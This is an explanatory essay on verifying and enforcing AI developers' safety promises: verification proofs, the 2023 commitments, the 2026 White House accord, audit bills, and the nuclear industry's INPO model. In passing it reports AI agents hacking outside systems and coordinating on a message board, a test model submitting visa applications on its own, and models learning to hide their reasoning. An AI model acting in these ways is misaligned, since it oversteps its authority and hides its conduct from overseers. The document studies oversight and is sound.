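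Such a proof could show that the model on sale is the one an auditor tested, but not that the model is safe. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and similar systems prove the calculations of a simplified whole-number version of a model, which can give different answers from the version customers use.

Song's alternative checks random pieces of the real calculation, which reliably catches large frauds but often misses small ones. If a provider faked half of the pieces, checking 20 of them would miss the fraud about once in a million times, but if it faked 2%, the same check would miss it two times out of three. At the system's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that allowance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources.

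Other proofs concern a model's test results. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor defines a property, such as performance on a given task, and the model's owner proves that the committed model has it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations the method covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But the owner has to run the test to produce the proof, so it presumably sees the questions. An enclave is therefore the better choice when both the test and the model are secret.

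Recomputation requires fewer resources. An auditor with a copy of the model regenerates a sample of its past answers and checks for differences, but small variations in how chips add numbers can change an answer even when nobody has cheated. Sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption reveal much less. The FAR.AI report describes this as an advantage between rival countries, which may accept a meter more readily than software inside their machines.

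### Disputes that need an inspector

The tools work best when the two sides can agree on a precise question beforehand.

| Dispute | What can settle it | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the developer rewrite its risk assessment after an incident? | A commitment | Whether the assessment was honest |
| How many incidents did the companies report altogether? | Secure aggregation | Whether each company counted everything |
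| Could the developer have trained its model on the test questions? | An enclave with independent attestation | Whether the questions were any good |
| Is the model on sale the one the auditor tested? | A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation | Whether the test was thorough |
| Why did a model attack another company? | An inspector with access to records and staff | Whatever the agreed scope excludes |
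| Did managers ignore a warning? | The same | Conversations that nobody recorded |

The last two disputes require inspectors because investigators can't write all their questions in advance. An enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, but an investigator who finds a strange message must be able to ask who else saw it. The outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. But they couldn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen during training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

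Apollo Research, a group that tests models for hidden aims, wants outsiders to examine the training itself. Its proposal, which MINT Research also describes, has three levels of access. At the first, evaluators test unfinished versions of a model, and an enclave could protect both the model and the tests. At the second, they examine training data and records. This is harder to do without seeing the contents, because evaluators may not know in advance what to look for. At the third, they review how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, engineers might repeatedly remove alarming reasoning from the training data, each time for a sensible reason, and the developer may eventually teach the model to hide its reasoning without anyone deciding to. Reviewers might discover this from the change log or the engineers, but not from a proof about the finished model.

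The false count in the three-company example needs the same treatment. To find the six incidents that B left out, an inspector would compare B's log with security alerts, emails and cloud bills, and talk to the engineers who were on call. The inspector would also need the power to demand those records, because a company willing to report 1 instead of 7 could also edit its log.

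## Whether voluntary promises can be enforced

An inspector can demand a company's records only if a law or contract gives them that power, and neither backs most of the safety promises American developers have made. A company that breaks a promise can still face consequences, but only if outsiders can tell and someone is in a position to respond. Researchers who tried to score developers' promises had trouble even telling whether companies had broken them.

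### What companies did about their 2023 promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to share information about dangers with governments and one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

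OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got no points.

Four of the indicators cover information sharing: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares with governments, whether a forum for sharing exists, and whether that forum covers risks. Belonging to the Frontier Model Forum presumably earns points on these indicators, so part of its members' lead may come from how the study scores companies. That part is at most about 13 percentage points, because each indicator is worth about 3.3.

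A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and a company may have a good reason to keep secret how it guards its model weights. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents, and a company could earn a point by describing a practice it doesn't follow.

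The study recommends that companies report what they did to meet a commitment, for instance six months after making it, and whether they would have done the same anyway. Such reports would mostly fix the first problem, but the second would remain until somebody inspected the companies.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

A promise also has to be specific enough for others to tell when it has been broken. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, but a framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. A company with the median score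 could therefore triple it by copying its peers.

The frameworks' wording is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than their scores. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking any promise. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

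California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework says only that the developer "may consider" pausing at a stated threshold, the developer doesn't violate it by continuing. Some frameworks had already become weaker before the law took effect, without a clear justification.

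The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also covers conduct outside the frameworks, and in its December 2025 edition no company scored above a C+. Scorecards like these can influence companies that worry about their reputation with regulators or with the researchers they want to hire, but they can't show whether a company with a good framework follows it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

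On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should set up. The accord gave no dates for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on December 3.

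| Layer in the accord | What the companies agreed in December |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it enters other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31 |
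| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by December 31, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text leaves open whether the four steps should later become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

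The closest thing to the promised committee so far is Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ruberry (2026) reported on October 4 in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The group took its first "action" in response to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The group's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

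At its October 15 meeting, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Any threat to penalize companies that report late therefore depends on powers agencies already have.

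By early December the companies had a timetable, but none of its deadlines had passed. Even after they pass, it may be hard to tell what the accord changed. The Associated Press points out that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with outside evaluators for years. A company could call an existing contract its external audit and meet the deadline without doing anything new.

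Some of the December promises are also worded more weakly than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which says that the companies agreed to hire an auditor, but only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. A company whose committee first met in June 2027 could still say it had aimed for January.

### What an audit can tell outsiders

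It is easy to verify that a developer has hired an auditor, but this reveals little unless the auditor can find problems and is willing to report them. Suppose that 30% of developers have a serious defect in their controls and that auditors never report a defect that isn't there. The 30% and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Type of audit | Serious defects the auditor reports | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
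| --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | None | 30% |
| The auditor reads the company's policies | 20% | 26% |
| The auditor examines records and tests the controls | 90% | 4% |
| The same, but the auditor drops half of its findings to keep the client | 45% | 19% |

Suppose 30% of developers are defective. An auditor who only reads their policies gives a clean report to 80% of the defective developers and to all of the sound ones. The chance of a defect after a clean report is then 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%, so customers who see the report know hardly more than they did before. A clean report from a thorough auditor is very useful, but it loses most of its value if the auditor is afraid of losing the client.

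To test controls rather than just read policies, an auditor needs access to the logs, the model and the staff, and the competence to understand them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that people who test models know how they behave and how attackers work, while traditional auditors know how to examine a company's governance and evidence. Neither group can judge everything alone. She mentions a joint product from an accountants' association and an AI certification company that combines an established security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents.

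Even a competent audit can be uninformative if its scope is too narrow. If the contract covers hacking tests but not the company's internal use of its models, a clean report is no evidence that the internal use is safe. Customers who see only the headline may not realise this.

Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does omit these rules.

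Financial auditing had this problem before AI did. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditor's report, but managers may still choose the auditor and set the fee.

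The accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems in the auditor's report, which is more than many voluntary schemes provide. But outsiders can't check the committee's work unless the company publishes some of the findings, and the December timetable sets no date for that. A public summary could list what the auditor examined, what the company excluded from the audit, how many serious defects the auditor found and how many remain open.

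### The audit bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before introducing a bill (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Act would create a licensed profession of AI auditors, called independent verification organisations.

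| | White House accord | Great American AI Act, June draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | The six companies that signed | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who may audit | Not defined | Organisations that CAISI licenses and oversees |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the company follows its own framework, and whether its safeguards are adequate |
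| How often | Not defined | Twice a year |
| What the company publishes | A roadmap for its technical controls | A safety framework and transparency reports |
| Whistleblowers | Not among the four layers | Developers may not retaliate against them |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the licensing and whistleblower provisions, and Cybersecurity Dive reports the revenue threshold. A developer would still hire its own auditor, so auditors would still face financial pressure to go easy on their clients. But an auditor that did so might lose its licence, and with it all its clients.

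American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a power to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which may be the most important difference. An auditor who checks only compliance has to approve a company that keeps a weak promise. Letting auditors judge adequacy would also reduce the advantage of writing a vague framework. They would need some definition of adequate, however, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office includes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the law would define. If that definition is loose, auditors will disagree and developers will look for the most lenient auditor.

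IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the draft would shield the auditors from liability. Without the threat of client lawsuits, auditors can write franker reports, but they also have less reason to be careful. The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois already requires yearly audits, so a federal law with weak enforcement could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

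On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the audit and transparency part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

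### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators have run a private inspection system for more than 40 years. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misdiagnosed the problem. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar fault 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December because they feared that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

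INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who watch people work and know from their own jobs what good practice looks like. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has shown them to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where those whose plants had bad grades had to sit among their peers.

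Utilities face financial consequences as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own liability insurance covers, every other operator may have to pay more than $150 million for each of its reactors. Each utility therefore has a financial stake in how well the others run their plants.

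The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to shut one down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it took an NRC order to make the company act on problems INPO had already found. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for new leadership, and the top executives soon left.

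INPO's secrecy encourages people to speak openly, just as NASA's encourages pilots to. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports that the industry had given it voluntarily. The public can accept this secrecy more easily because the NRC publishes its own inspection findings. Still, both INPO and the NRC failed to notice in time that acid was eating a large hole in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, which workers found in 2002.

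AI developers have one of INPO's conditions to some extent. The hacking incidents of 2026 brought investigations and lawsuits for several companies, so they have some reason to care about one another's mistakes. They lack most of the others:

- No American regulator has permanent inspectors inside AI companies or a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office comes closer, but it is small.
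- No mutual insurer ties developers' premiums to a safety grade, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident.
- Most utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer could not take their customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things that OpenAI could use, and the visit would raise antitrust questions.
- INPO can compare dozens of similar plants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their technology changes within months.

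Independent evaluators could replace the visiting engineers, which would solve much of the third problem. Insurance would be harder to arrange because insurers have little data on how often AI accidents happen or how much they cost. A law that shared liability among developers could work without such data, since the nuclear version only needs to divide the costs after an accident. But careful developers would have to pay for accidents caused by careless ones, and might reasonably demand a say in who may join.

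The oil industry copied only part of the INPO model. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies compete more than utilities do, and said the institute should be independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby group. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning could face similar doubts, because it would start without the backing of an insurer or a regulator.

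### What else could make a broken promise costly

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken a promise. On the day of the accord, Basu reports, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee might have been the right place for such concerns, but only if employees could reach it without going through the executives who had dismissed the warnings.

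Legal protection for these employees is patchy. California's law covers only some of them, and the federal ban on retaliation is still a proposal. Of two older laws that can help, one protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The other, the False Claims Act, lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Neither law covers an employee who reports a dangerous practice that involves no fraud.

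Consumer protection law can give a voluntary promise legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when none had, the FTC could treat this as deception even though no law required the audit. Vague promises are much harder to enforce this way, as are promises a company made only to the White House and never repeated to customers.

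The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, a power the accord doesn't give anyone.

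Punishment is slower, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the FTC's means of obtaining money for a first deception. The agency often settles for an order governing the company's conduct. Violating that order can bring large penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook paid over privacy in 2019. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. This could make companies take their promises more seriously, but it also puts the choice of whom to investigate close to the White House, which has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic.

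Investors can punish a company by selling its shares or suing it. Securities law prohibits misleading statements about matters important to investors, so a listed developer that falsely claimed to have completed an audit could face a lawsuit. General warnings help protect the company, because investors who have read them will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told of the risks. Basu notes, for example, that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors also care mainly about losses to the company, which may be much smaller than the losses to everyone else.

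Customers have more direct leverage. A government department or a large bank could require a developer to provide a full audit report, and could cancel the contract if the developer refused. A promise that has no legal force in the accord would then be binding under the contract. If the customer were the federal government, a developer that knowingly made a false statement to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Officials could use contracts to reward friends or punish critics, so the same published conditions should apply to every supplier.

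### The case for flexibility and the case for binding duties

Robles reports that the vice president said the accord reflected the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Speed is a good argument for this approach. The accord had deadlines nine weeks after it was signed, while a draft law released in June had not been enacted by December. Companies can also try different kinds of audit before anyone knows which works best, and change them without waiting for Congress. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* adds that voluntary measures let companies pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. For example, a safety team may write a more candid risk assessment if prosecutors won't be reading it.

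The argument for binding duties is that reluctant companies either never join a voluntary scheme or leave when it becomes expensive, and the companies that remain have to compete with rivals that avoided the expense. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

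A law needs a serious penalty to make developers keep their promises. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a developer that skipped $5 million worth of promised testing would still save $4 million. A badly written law can also be worse than a badly written promise, because it lasts longer and may block better state laws.

The two arguments mostly apply to different parts of an audit. Tests for dangerous behaviour change every few months, so they are better left to standards. The requirements for a qualified auditor, full access, a published summary and a deadline for repairs change much more slowly, so Congress could impose them by law. The June draft moves roughly in this direction.

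The accord will provide some evidence on whether a law is necessary. By the end of January 2027, the six companies could name their auditors, describe what each may examine and promise to publish a summary of the findings. If most of them do so, the case for waiting to pass a law becomes stronger. If they announce only that they have hired an auditor, outsiders will be in much the same position as the researchers who tried to score the promises of 2023.
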